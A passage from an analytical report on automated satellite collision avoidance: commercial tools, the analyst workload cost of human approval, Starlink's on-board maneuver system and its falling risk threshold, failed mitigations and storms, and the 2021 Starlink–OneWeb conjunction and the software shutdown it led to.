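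The small early burn looks best if the satellite can take the same images tomorrow, but the mission team may prefer to wait if the satellite is photographing a flood. Software can make that choice only if someone has already entered the value of 90 minutes of images on that day.

### Commercial tools

Several companies sell or are developing similar software, but public accounts mostly describe contracts and plans. Sensors and Systems reports that the manufacturer German Orbital Systems hired Neuraspace, a Portuguese company that also worked on AutoCA, to support Pathfinder A, a pilot satellite for ESA's Celeste navigation project. The service includes automated screening, conjunction classification and maneuver planning. The contract shows that a customer considered the service worth buying, but not how often its operators accept the proposed maneuvers or how much time the service saves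 them.

The French company Look Up wants to automate collision avoidance from start to finish. Its ATLAS² program combines the company's own radars with software that assesses conjunctions and recommends maneuvers. Another French company, Skynopy, will connect the system to its 17 ground station sites, according to Military Aerospace's *Look Up selects Skynopy to advance automated satellite collision avoidance*. The partners will first design the system and build a simulator of the radio links. If the design passes review, they plan a live test with a working satellite, from radar detection to the burn. That would be a more complete test than most of the experiments planned for the CREAM satellite. The announced sequence could run with or without a person approving the burn, which would greatly affect what the test shows about automation.

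A few minutes' delay rarely decides whether a maneuver succeeds, despite the article's emphasis on minutes, because the burn's effect grows in proportion to the time left before TCA. A ten-minute delay reduces the shift by about 1 percent when TCA is 12 hours away and by about 6 percent when it is three hours away. Minutes matter mainly when a delay makes the operator miss a ground contact, which could delay the maneuver by an orbit or more. A larger network of ground stations reduces that risk even if the decision takes just as long.

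The founder of the US startup BQP claims that its software can simulate the motion of every object in orbit in under 30 minutes, compared with about 40 days for existing tools, according to Mediasat's *BQP Is Building an Autopilot to Help Satellites Dodge Space Junk* (2026), which draws on a report in Fortune. BQP also claims to be up to 2,000 times faster than Orekit, a widely used free library for orbit calculations. These are probably two versions of the same claim, since 40 days is about 1,900 times as long as 30 minutes. The software has passed ground tests on a partner's hardware, and the founder says the next test will be on the International Space Station.

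Faster calculation would help a tool check hundreds of possible burns against the full catalog, but it would not improve poor tracking of the debris or speed up another operator's reply. The article also repeats a NASA estimate that an average avoidance maneuver uses about $1 million worth of fuel. Burns like the ones above use a few grams of propellant, which cannot cost that much. The figure might make sense as the value of lost satellite lifetime, or for much larger maneuvers, but it is a poor basis for estimating what automation would save on an ordinary burn.

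Neither these accounts nor the CREAM papers include any measurement of workload. Gugeanu writes that AutoCA supports round-the-clock operations "with less manpower," but he works for its developer and gives no figures. Percentages in this market should therefore count as sales claims unless the seller can show how they were measured. A fair test would give analysts the same conjunctions with and without the tool and compare the speed and quality of their decisions.

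### Which minutes disappear

The tools should save the most time on work that analysts now do between other programs: collecting messages, recalculating Pc, trying different burns and checking each one for new conjunctions. They cannot save as much time on the decision. The following times are invented, but their total is consistent with ESA's statement that each detailed study takes hours.

| Task | Without the tool | With the tool |
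|---|---|---|
| Collect data and recalculate Pc | 80 minutes | 0 |
| Design burns and check for new conjunctions | 70 minutes | 0 |
| Check the tool's inputs and options | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Consult the mission team and decide | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 180 minutes | 45 minutes |

The tool saves 75 percent of the time in this example. Making it faster would save nothing more, because the remaining 45 minutes are all human work. At ESA's 2019 figure of two studies per satellite per week, a fleet of 100 satellites would need 600 hours of analysis a week without the tool and 150 with it. A fleet of 400 satellites would need 600 hours a week even with the tool.

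The table also leaves out work that is not tied to a single conjunction. Someone has to enter the mission's limits and keep them current, set the thresholds, and investigate cases where the software fails or gives strange advice. ESA wants people without technical training to be able to enter new traffic rules into CREAM, but someone would still need to test what each new rule does. Software on the satellite also needs regular updates, including new settings and a current catalog of nearby objects.

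If every burn requires approval, an analyst must be on call at night whether a case takes 45 minutes or three hours to study. On-call work was one of the two burdens that ESA wanted CREAM to reduce.

An operator could save far more time by requiring approval only for burns. ESA's figures suggest that about one detailed study in a hundred ends with a maneuver. In the fleet of 100 satellites, that would mean about two approvals a week, or an hour and a half of work. Approving every burn would protect the operator from unnecessary or badly designed maneuvers, but the software would close the other 198 cases by itself and could overlook a collision in one of them.

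A compromise would be to send analysts the no-go cases that rest on weak data. *Intelligent decision support for collision avoidance manoeuvre planning under uncertainty* (Sanchez and Vasile, 2022) describes software that could help find them, because it classifies conjunctions by both the Pc and its uncertainty. Analysts could then study the diluted cases and leave the well-tracked ones to the software. How much work this saved would depend on how many cases fell into each group.

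### Approval and software on the satellite

Approval is an even greater obstacle when the software runs on the satellite. Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues, in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, compare four ways to divide the work between the ground and the satellite. In the traditional one, the ground does everything. In the second, the ground uploads a finished maneuver, and the satellite decides shortly before the burn whether it is still needed. In a more flexible version, the ground uploads several maneuvers that the satellite can combine. In the most independent one, the satellite assesses the risk and designs the burn itself, using a small catalog of nearby objects that the ground updates.

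The team developing the on-board software rules out a design in which the satellite plans a burn and then waits for the ground to check it. Once a person has to respond, the operator again needs a contact with the satellite, a safety margin and someone on duty. The team concluded from earlier CREAM studies that the time and cost are then nearly the same as if the ground had done everything. This is an engineering judgment, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound. Most of the delay comes from reaching a person and getting an answer back, so calculating the burn on board saves little time.

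Operators surveyed by Cerrada and colleagues still emphasized the need for a fast and reliable way to abort a maneuver that software had planned. This would let them veto maneuvers, which takes much less time than approving them. But if the satellite plans a burn 20 minutes before firing its thrusters, an analyst could stop an obvious mistake without having time to repeat the assessment.

Uploading a fully planned maneuver in advance avoids much of this conflict. The analyst can study the burn during the day, have it screened and approve it on the condition that the risk remains high. The satellite then decides only whether to carry out the burn, at the last moment, when its data are newest. At worst, it carries out an unnecessary burn that the analyst has already approved, or cancels one that was needed.

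The danger of a wrong cancellation depends on how good the satellite's information is. Forte argues that on-board software can use newer and more accurate local information. This is true of the satellite's own position, which a navigation receiver measures continuously, but operators usually know their satellite's orbit well, and most of the uncertainty comes from the debris. GMV's payload has an optional camera for detecting nearby objects. Without it, the satellite depends on the ground for information about the debris, so even a late decision has to rely on the debris data in the last upload.

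## Starlink's automated maneuvers

SpaceX's Starlink satellites assess their own conjunctions, plan burns and fire their thrusters without waiting for approval. They do this every day, while GMV's on-board software has yet to be tried in orbit. The constellation, which provides internet access, grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 by June 2026, according to Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). Starlink has more experience with automatic avoidance than any other fleet, but almost all the evidence about that experience comes from SpaceX.

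### How a satellite chooses its burn

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA and SpaceX, explains in detail how SpaceX worked around slow screening. The US squadron screens every eight hours, but Starlink satellites change their plans much more often. SpaceX therefore has the squadron screen a very large volume around each satellite's predicted path. The resulting conjunction data messages (CDMs) cover most nearby objects, including those that would matter only if the satellite maneuvered. With these messages on board, the satellite can check a new path without waiting for another screening.

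About every ten minutes, the on-board software repeats the same steps:

1. It updates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. It checks whether the satellite will stay in its assigned slot in the constellation, and plans a burn if it will not.
3. It compares the path with the uploaded CDMs and calculates the collision risk.
4. If a risk is too high, it changes the path and checks again until it finds one that is safe enough.
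5. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next opportunity.

Routine plans freeze 12 hours ahead, or three hours ahead for satellites that are climbing or descending, and after that only the collision avoidance software can change them. SpaceX (2021) wrote in an April 2021 letter to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the constellation, that avoidance maneuvers take place about 12 hours before the time of closest approach (TCA). A burn must not push another conjunction above the same threshold, according to a SpaceX statement in Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns & Shares Key Safety Features*. The burn can still cause problems beyond the period the software checks, and the designers accept that the satellite will then have to move again.

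The procedure that Hejduk and colleagues describe compares a calculated risk with a fixed threshold and searches for a safer path. This needs no machine learning, although press reports sometimes call the system artificial intelligence. They also consider "autonomous" misleading, since it hardly matters whether the satellite or the ground does the calculation if data flow quickly between them. Like GMV's planned system, a Starlink satellite has accurate data on its own position but relies on the ground for data on debris.

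In an August 2021 presentation to the FCC, SpaceX said its satellites evaluate risks and plan maneuvers without human input while people keep an oversight role, according to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision*. Tesmanian, a blog that covers SpaceX, quotes the company's promise in the same presentation that someone is always on call to answer other operators. This is automatic mode with a possible override. SpaceX does not report how many burns its staff examine or how often they stop one.

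Starlink staff do spend time coordinating with other operators. In its July 2026 report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) counts hundreds of contacts in six months, or at most a few a day. When another operator's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, the two operators usually divide responsibility by time. The other operator handles the risk well in advance, and Starlink takes over close to the time of closest approach (TCA), so its satellite can still move if the other has not.

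SpaceX's planners route Starlink satellites around the International Space Station and China's space station weeks ahead, with the automatic system as a backup for approaches that this planning does not prevent. They leave at least 5 kilometers vertically, 1,000 kilometers along the station's path or 40 kilometers to the side. SpaceX described these precautions in *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* in April 2022, four months after China complained to the United Nations that its station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites.

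### A falling threshold

In April 2021, Starlink satellites maneuvered at a probability of collision (Pc) of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the common threshold, and SpaceX's December 2022 filing gives the same value. The first reduction, to 1 in 1 million, appeared in SpaceX's July 2024 filing (Pultarova, *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*, 2024). De Selding reported a second reduction in 2025 (*Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*). The value was 3 in 10 million in the December 2025 filing, according to an article that Alta Grove republished. It had not changed by July 2026, so the often-quoted figure of 1 in 1 million is out of date.

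SpaceX reports its maneuvers to the FCC every six months.

| Period | Threshold | Avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2020–May 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,219 |
| Dec. 2021–May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| June–Nov. 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 13,612 |
| Dec. 2022–May 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,299 |
| June–Nov. 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | about 25,000 |
| Dec. 2023–May 2024 | 1 in 1,000,000 | nearly 50,000 |
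| June–Nov. 2024 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,666 |
| Dec. 2024–May 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| June–Nov. 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| Dec. 2025–May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

The figure for late 2024 may cover only part of the fleet. Space Intel Report gives it alongside a rate of about 35 maneuvers per satellite per year, which would imply a fleet of about 2,900 satellites, but Starlink had about 7,000. If the count is partial, the jump in early 2025 was smaller than it looks.

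First-generation satellites made 65,137 of the maneuvers in the latest total, or about 36 per satellite per year. Second-generation satellites made 142,015, or about 46 per satellite per year, which is one about every eight days. SpaceNews reported that David Goldstein of SpaceX told a conference that the average in early 2021 was one or two maneuvers per satellite in six months.

The ten objects that caused the most maneuvers in the latest report are all satellites. Together they caused 13,541, or 6.5 percent of the total. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809. Debris was a larger problem four years earlier. In its July 2022 filing, SpaceX reported that more than 1,700 of 6,873 maneuvers were to avoid fragments of one satellite that Russia had destroyed in a weapons test.

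### What a low threshold buys

The formula for Pc gives the predicted miss distance below which a satellite has to move. For a threshold T, a combined radius R and a position uncertainty σ, that distance is

d = σ · √(2 · ln(R² / 2σ²T))

The table uses the earlier example of two objects with a combined radius of 10 meters. Its last two columns show how often the analyst or the software would overlook two objects heading for a direct hit.

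| σ | Move if the miss is below, at 1 in 10,000 | Move if the miss is below, at 3 in 10 million | Direct hits overlooked at 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits overlooked at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 450 m | 820 m | 8% | 0.02% |
| 500 m | 590 m | 1,800 m | 50% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 m | never | 3,200 m | 100% | 0.6% |
| 2,000 m | never | 5,500 m | 100% | 2.4% |

SpaceX's threshold does much to counter dilution. It allows a direct hit to be recognized until the uncertainty exceeds about 13 kilometers, instead of about 700 meters. In these four cases, a Starlink satellite would keep a margin of roughly three to four standard deviations, close to what critics of Pc proposed with the false confidence theorem.

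SpaceX's threshold leads to more burns. If predicted misses are spread evenly over the encounter plane, the number of burns grows with the area inside the distance d. At SpaceX's threshold, that area is about three times as large when σ is 200 meters and about nine times as large when σ is 500 meters.

### About 1,140 maneuvers a day

The 207,152 maneuvers took place over 182 days, or about 1,140 a day. If an analyst spent one hour on each, the work would fill about 142 eight-hour shifts every day, and SpaceX would need about 240 analysts, each working 220 days a year. Even one minute per maneuver would take 19 hours a day.

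The actual review workload would be higher, because analysts also study conjunctions that end without a maneuver. These made up about 99% of conjunctions at ESA in 2019.

Most of the maneuvers result from SpaceX's low threshold. Hugh Lewis, a British professor of astronautics who follows Starlink's reports, estimated in Pultarova's 2024 article that the satellites would have made about 25,000 maneuvers instead of nearly 50,000 if SpaceX had kept the old threshold. By that estimate, lowering the threshold tenfold doubled the count. If the same ratio holds over the whole range, the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 36,000 maneuvers in the latest half-year, or 200 a day. This rough extrapolation agrees with the areas above. It suggests that the usual threshold would eliminate about five-sixths of the maneuvers, and that reviewing the rest would still fill 25 shifts a day.

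SpaceX can use such a low threshold because no person reviews each case. An operator that requires human approval must spend staff time on every extra alert, so it has a reason to accept more risk per conjunction.

Avoidance burns use little propellant. If each of a satellite's 46 burns a year changed its speed by 1 centimeter per second, the total would be about half a meter per second a year. Climbing from its parking orbit at 350 kilometers to a service orbit at 550 kilometers takes about 110 meters per second. Satellites on station also make small burns, often daily, to hold their slots, so an avoidance maneuver is usually one more adjustment. Each maneuver does use propellant and shorten a satellite's life, as Lewis points out, but if the burns are this small, the loss is minor for a satellite that SpaceX expects to replace after about five years.

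### When data about the other object are wrong

The FCC requires SpaceX to report every case in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. SpaceX reported 22 such cases for the six months to May 2026, or about one for every 9,400 maneuvers.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 12 |
| New satellites without adequate screening or predictions after launch | 5 |
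| Outage of the US service that delivers CDMs | 3 |
| Maneuvering satellite with a poor or missing ephemeris | 2 |

SpaceX attributes the 22 missed maneuvers to poor or late information about the other object, not to its own software or thrusters. Five cases involved one poorly tracked object, RBSP A, which has long booms and follows an elongated orbit. At SpaceX's threshold, a missed maneuver usually means a very small risk, but the filing does not give the collision probability for each case.

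SpaceX complains that some operators upload no ephemerides for long periods or announce maneuvers too late for screening. Others, it says, publish impossible paths, such as a suborbital trajectory for a satellite in a stable circular orbit, or covariances that are far too small. Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. According to the article that Alta Grove republished, some governments and companies prefer not to deal with a private firm, and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs has passed messages between operators in several cases.

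A low threshold offers some protection against covariances that are too small. In the earlier example, such an error lowered Pc to about 7 in a million, at which a Starlink satellite would still maneuver but an operator using the usual threshold would not. No threshold helps if the other satellite changes course without notice.

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was expected to pass about 9,000 meters from another operator's satellite. The other operator did not share its satellite's ephemeris. Five hours before closest approach, that satellite maneuvered, cutting the predicted miss distance to about 60 meters. SpaceX detected the change and issued new conjunction data messages (CDMs), and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection.

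SpaceX made the detection with Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the fleet's star trackers. Star trackers are small cameras that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, and they also record objects that cross their view. SpaceX counts about 30 million such crossings a day from nearly 30,000 cameras. Its software uses these sightings to calculate the objects' orbits and screens for conjunctions within minutes.

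SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if it had required human approval, but the numbers offer limited support for this. At the average thrust needed for a normal climb, a Starlink satellite takes about five and a half minutes to change its speed by 1 centimeter per second. A burn of that length four hours before TCA moves the satellite about 430 meters by TCA. Had approval delayed the burn by an hour, it would still have moved the satellite 320 meters. A prompt analyst could have approved this one maneuver in time, though not 1,140 a day. The fast detection was much more important, because five hours is less than the eight-hour interval between the US squadron's screenings, so the conjunction could have passed before the next one.

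SpaceX is the only source for this account and does not name the other satellite. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites* reports another encounter, in December 2025, in which a newly launched Chinese spacecraft came within 200 meters of Starlink-6079. In its July 2026 filing, SpaceX attributes three of the 22 failed mitigations to satellites from a Chinese rocket launched on December 10, apparently the same launch.

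SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators free of charge on August 25, 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that it covers only the lower part of low orbit and that star trackers are not telescopes. Stargaze also detects maneuvers only after they have begun. SpaceX says that an operator's own ephemeris remains the best source for where a satellite is going.

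### Storms and thousands of satellites moving at once

A geomagnetic storm can make the predictions for every object in low orbit less accurate at the same time. Energy from the Sun heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites, lowering their orbits. If a forecast puts an object's average height 100 meters too high, the object will be about 14 kilometers ahead of its predicted position after a day, because objects in lower orbits move faster. That error is many times larger than the uncertainties in the examples above.

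The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 was the strongest in two decades. It lowered satellites by nearly 800 meters, and dead satellites and debris may have sunk by several kilometers in four days, according to a study that Pultarova cites. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, found that thousands of satellites then began maneuvering at once, most of them Starlinks regaining altitude. Each satellite's software was working as intended, but the US squadron and other operators had to predict conjunctions while the debris was off its forecast path and much of the active population was changing course.

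No collision followed, but storms do cause some maneuvers to fail. According to Space Intel Report, SpaceX reported 100 cases in the second half of 2024 in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, 25 of them during severe geomagnetic storms. In those storms, drag changed so quickly that the warnings came too late. Failures fell to 22 in the latest half-year, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to SpaceX without knowing how stormy each period was.

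Maneuvers also make predictions less accurate when space weather is calm. A 2023 study by COMSPOC, a US company that tracks satellites, found that a satellite can be up to 40 kilometers from its forecast position in the days after an avoidance maneuver. SpaceX says it now publishes its ephemerides every hour, which helps operators that use them directly. Hourly updates help much less if the other satellite also replans at short notice, a problem that NASA addressed in its Starling test.

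### The CRASH Clock

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposed the CRASH Clock, an estimate of the average time until two cataloged objects collide if no satellite makes avoidance maneuvers. As of May 2026, the estimate was 2.5 days.

The model treats objects in orbit somewhat like molecules in a gas. The collision rate depends on their density in each layer, their size and their relative speed. Doubling the number of objects in a layer roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. An average time to collision of 2.5 days corresponds to a 33 percent chance of a collision in the first day and a 94 percent chance in the first week.

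The main objection to the scenario is that a complete loss of control everywhere is very unlikely, because operators use different satellites, software and ground stations. Partial failures are common, however. In late 2024, SpaceX had three interruptions in its supply of conjunction data messages (CDMs) from the US service, lasting between 9 and 24 hours, and a 17-hour failure of one of its own ground services. It managed the risk with data from other suppliers.

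The model's assumption of random motion is also doubtful for the first hours after control fails. Starlink satellites start out in slots that keep them apart, and their software has already checked the path ahead, so the first day would probably be safer than the model implies. This advantage would fade as the satellites drifted out of their slots.

The clock estimates the time to the first collision, not to a chain reaction. Low orbits eventually clear themselves, but slowly compared with the time on the clock. SpaceX estimates that a failed satellite at about 460 kilometers will take 0.81 years to come down. The clock is best understood as a measure of dependence on active control, because it indicates how quickly operators would have to restore that control after a general failure. It does not give the probability of such a failure.

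### No collisions so far, and the risk that remains

SpaceX reported in its July 2022 filing that the maneuvers of the preceding six months had resulted in no collisions. Its July 2026 filing does not include such a statement, but no collision between a working Starlink satellite and a cataloged object is publicly known.

The significance of this record depends on how dangerous the conjunctions were. Many in the latest half-year had a Pc above the threshold. If all had been exactly at the threshold, the 207,152 maneuvers would have prevented an expected 0.06 collisions, and there would probably have been no collision without them. Assuming evenly spread misses, a combined radius of 10 meters and an uncertainty of 1 kilometer, the maneuvers prevented about two collisions. With an uncertainty of 200 meters, they prevented about 31. SpaceX could settle the question by publishing the Pc values.

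Lewis praises SpaceX's management but still expects a collision. In Pultarova's 2026 article, he argues that each maneuver reduces the risk to about one in a million, but that this remaining risk adds up over a million maneuvers. He thinks Starlink could reach a total of one million maneuvers by June 2027 and make more than a million a year by 2030. SpaceX has applied to expand the constellation to 100,000 satellites.

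The published maneuver counts add up to about 670,000 by the end of May 2026, excluding the second half of 2021, for which there is no published count. The table shows what different levels of remaining risk would mean.

| Risk left after each maneuver | Expected collisions per million maneuvers | Chance of no collision in 670,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 51% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.3 | 82% |
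| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Even if Lewis's figure of one in a million is correct, there was about an even chance of no collisions so far, so the lack of collisions doesn't disprove it. But his figure is higher than the current threshold of 3 in 10 million. The software keeps changing a satellite's path until the calculated risk is acceptable, so the risk left after a maneuver should be below that threshold by SpaceX's calculation. Lewis's figure would be realistic only if that calculation underestimates the risk.

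The calculated collision probability (Pc) may well understate the real risk. The 22 failed mitigations, the storms and the bad ephemerides all involve risks that were not included in the Pc at the time of the decision. NASA made a similar objection to SpaceX's assumption of zero risk, and advised against treating thrusters, detection systems and software as 100 percent reliable. Conjunctions below the threshold also add small risks, and no maneuver protects a satellite against debris too small to track.

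When SpaceX lowers its threshold for maneuvering, the number of maneuvers rises but the total risk should fall, because satellites now move in cases where they previously would not have. Lewis's arithmetic therefore does not mean that the maneuvers cause the danger, and the number of maneuvers is a poor measure of danger over periods in which the threshold changed. The threshold did not change between the last two half-years, and the number of maneuvers still rose by 39 percent.

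Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, is more concerned about wasted effort. He told Pultarova that drag makes the predictions so uncertain that satellites are often "dodging ghosts." At such a low threshold, nearly every burn responds to an approach that would not have ended in a collision, and the same is true of most burns at the usual threshold. The low threshold is sensible as long as burns stay small and do not disturb other operators' predictions too much.

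Outsiders can check some of this against public orbit data, but the maneuver counts and the explanations for failures come from SpaceX, and the counts do not always agree. Grant Privett, on the British Astronomical Association's forum, quotes a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which SpaceX claims more than 1,000 automated avoidance maneuvers a day in 2025. SpaceX's reports to the FCC for December 2024 to November 2025 give an average of about 800 a day. The company may have counted different things in the two filings.

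Few other operators publish comparable figures, and SpaceX has repeatedly asked the FCC to require them from every operator serving the United States, as Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports. Sgobba goes further and wants companies to state before launch how many avoidance maneuvers a constellation will need each year, and whether its satellites carry enough fuel and automation to perform them.

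## Starlink and OneWeb in 2021: an automated system switched off on request

In April 2021, SpaceX turned off the collision-avoidance software on one Starlink satellite at the request of OneWeb, a UK-backed company building a competing internet constellation. OneWeb wanted to move one of its own satellites out of the way and could not tell what the Starlink satellite would do. SpaceX said the software was working normally.

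### The warning and the calls

OneWeb-0178 was one of 36 satellites that OneWeb launched on March 25. On its way to a higher orbit, it had to pass Starlink-1546, which was then at an altitude of about 450 kilometers. At the time, the US Space Force's 18th Space Control Squadron checked for possible collisions on behalf of satellite operators. According to OneWeb's account, reported by SpaceNews, the squadron predicted on March 30 that the two satellites would pass about 60 meters apart on April 3, with a probability of collision (Pc) of 1.3 percent, or 130 times the usual maneuver threshold.

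SpaceX gave its own chronology to the FCC on April 20.

| Time (UTC) | Event, according to SpaceX |
|---|---|
| April 1, 18:26 | OneWeb emails about a military notice. SpaceX replies within minutes that Starlink-1546 can maneuver. |
| April 2, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details. SpaceX explains its threshold and the usual timing of its burns. |
| April 2, 17:30 | On a first call, SpaceX offers to maneuver manually. Both companies agree to wait for the next conjunction data message (CDM). |
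| April 2, 19:15 | On a second call, OneWeb decides to maneuver and asks SpaceX to turn off the avoidance software. SpaceX does so. |
| April 2, 22:50 | OneWeb sends its maneuver plan, which the squadron has screened. |
| April 3, 11:27 | OneWeb-0178 maneuvers. |

The two starting dates may be compatible. SpaceX says the squadron sends special alerts only when closest approach is less than 72 hours away, Pc is above 1 in 10,000 and the predicted miss distance is under 1 kilometer. On March 30 closest approach was still more than 72 hours away, so the first figures probably came in an ordinary CDM and the alert followed on April 1.

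By the first call, the estimates of Pc differed widely. LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects with its own radars, put it well below 1 in 100,000, the threshold at which Starlink satellites then maneuvered. The 1.3 percent figure came from comparing SpaceX's and OneWeb's own orbit data. SpaceX says OneWeb acknowledged on the call that the covariances in its ephemerides were too small and that this was a known problem. SpaceX therefore gave less weight to any message based on them.

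The formula for Pc shows how much such an error matters. The FCC (2021) notes that SpaceX assumes a radius of 10 meters for its satellites, so this report assumes a combined radius of 12 meters for the pair. At a predicted miss of 60 meters, a Pc of 1.3 percent requires a position uncertainty between 34 and 56 meters. If the real uncertainty was 1 kilometer, Pc drops to about 7 in 100,000. The covariance that was too small exaggerated the risk here because the predicted miss was so short, although in other cases it can hide a risk.

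According to SpaceX, the valid messages gave a Pc between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 while the companies were talking. With a predicted miss of 60 meters, that range corresponds to an uncertainty of roughly 0.8 to 2.7 kilometers. Uncertainty that large heavily dilutes the Pc, so these values did not prove that the pass was safe either.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled its system so that OneWeb could steer its satellite away. That matches SpaceX's chronology, but he later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and had switched the system off for that reason. SpaceX replied that it had offered to maneuver and that OneWeb had requested the shutdown.

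The companies also disagree about the first emails. McLaughlin said in a Telegraph report carried by the NZ Herald that OneWeb's engineers got no response at first and were then told not to worry. SpaceX says it answered within minutes.

SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this in a filing a day later and stood by its account, though it called the exchange of data between the engineers "outstanding." Both companies had something to gain, because SpaceX wanted permission to move more than 2,800 planned satellites to lower orbits and OneWeb opposed it. On April 14, OneWeb had asked an FCC commissioner to require SpaceX to coordinate closely rather than rely only on its automated system. In *OneWeb, SpaceX worked well together to avoid an unlikely collision*, de Selding supported neither company's complaint. He judged that the operators had cooperated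 well but that industry practice and regulation were inadequate for the traffic to come.

The squadron put the final miss distance at 1,120 meters and LeoLabs at 1,072 meters. SpaceX insisted in its letter to the FCC that the satellites "would not have collided even if no maneuver had been conducted" (Gohd, 2021, *SpaceX and OneWeb satellites didn't have a close call in space after all*). The final distance cannot prove that, because it includes the effect of OneWeb's burn. The messages that arrived between the plan and the burn are better evidence, since they showed a Pc that was below the usual thresholds and falling. But SpaceX did not specify in its chronology whether those messages already assumed that OneWeb would maneuver, which would have lowered the Pc.

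### Why two sensible decisions can cancel out

Suppose the OneWeb satellite will pass 60 meters above the Starlink satellite, and each can raise its path by 1,000 meters at that point. Both operators have a reason to raise their satellite, because the OneWeb satellite is already climbing and the Starlink satellite regularly has to regain height lost to drag. The table gives the distance between the satellites for each combination of choices.

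| | Starlink stays | Starlink rises |
|---|---|---|
| **OneWeb stays** | 60 m | 940 m |
| **OneWeb rises** | 1,060 m | 60 m |

Either maneuver alone removes the collision risk, but making both brings it back. In *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, Silverstein (2023) also warns of this risk when operators make the same evasive move.

If the Starlink satellite moved down instead, the two would pass 2,060 meters apart. SpaceX had told OneWeb that a Starlink satellite typically makes a single burn along its path, but that burn can speed the satellite up or slow it down. So OneWeb could not know whether its own maneuver would leave the satellites 60 or 2,060 meters apart. Other operators had the same complaint, according to a report by The Verge carried in Slashdot's *How OneWeb, SpaceX Satellites Dodged a Potential Collision in Orbit*.

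Fixed roles ensure that exactly one satellite moves, provided both operators keep to them. A rule that sends the upper satellite up and the lower one down fails when the predicted gap is 60 meters and the uncertainty is several hundred, because two operators with different data may disagree about which satellite is on top. If both operators instead decide at random, independently and with the same probability of moving, exactly one of them moves in at most half the cases, and only when that probability is one half.

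The timing in April 2021 made conflicting maneuvers possible. Starlink satellites usually maneuvered about 12 hours before the time of closest approach (TCA). OneWeb's burn at 11:27 came before TCA, so the Starlink satellite would normally have maneuvered after 23:27 the night before, when OneWeb had already finished its plan. A Starlink burn then would have made OneWeb's screening out of date, and a routine rescreening could have used up much of the remaining time. The software might have done nothing, because Pc was falling, but OneWeb could not have known that when it made its request.

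### What the override gave OneWeb, and what it cost

McLaughlin said OneWeb's engineers would not accept a fully automated response because "we had no idea how it worked." He added that SpaceX later offered to open its algorithm to OneWeb. Seeing the algorithm would have been of limited help, because the software's choice depends on the latest CDMs. Even someone who fully understood the software could not predict on Friday evening what it would do on Saturday morning. SpaceX also published its satellites' ephemerides and covariances, but the software can change the planned path after an ephemeris is published. OneWeb needed assurance that the path would not change, which SpaceX gave by turning the software off.

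This override was unusual because the people who wanted it did not control the satellite. They had to reach someone at SpaceX who understood the request and had the authority to carry it out.

While the software was off, Starlink-1546 could not avoid a third object automatically, and SpaceX would have had to step in manually if OneWeb's burn had failed. At the maneuver rate of early 2021, a satellite had only about a 1 percent chance of needing the software on a given day. At the 2026 rate, the chance would be about 12 percent, so switching the software off is a much less attractive way to coordinate than it was in 2021.

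### Was OneWeb right to move?

The harmless outcome is little evidence of whether the decision was right. On the evening of April 2, OneWeb had a warning of 1.3 percent, a much lower estimate from LeoLabs and no new message from the squadron. Even if the true risk was either 1.3 percent or zero, OneWeb would have had to be more than 99 percent sure that the warning was wrong to bring the expected risk below 1 in 10,000. It had strong reason to doubt the warning, because its own covariances were at fault, but correcting them would only have replaced an exaggerated Pc with a diluted one. According to SpaceX, the valid estimates were still above the threshold at which a Starlink satellite would have moved.

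OneWeb also had less time than SpaceX. It needed about three and a half hours after the second call to finish its plan, and the burn came more than 12 hours after that. The squadron's next message arrived after the plan was complete. If OneWeb had waited for that message and then taken just as long, it would have maneuvered after 15:00 on April 3, perhaps too late. More generally, Silverstein says that satellites that need several orbits to get clear cannot wait for better data, while more agile ones can.

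That difference is also the best argument against OneWeb's choice. SpaceX could have waited, and had offered to maneuver. If OneWeb had not maneuvered and had let SpaceX decide last, probably neither satellite would have had to move. The two companies had done something similar in March 2020, when Starlink-1057 moved automatically to avoid OneWeb-0052 after the companies had talked.

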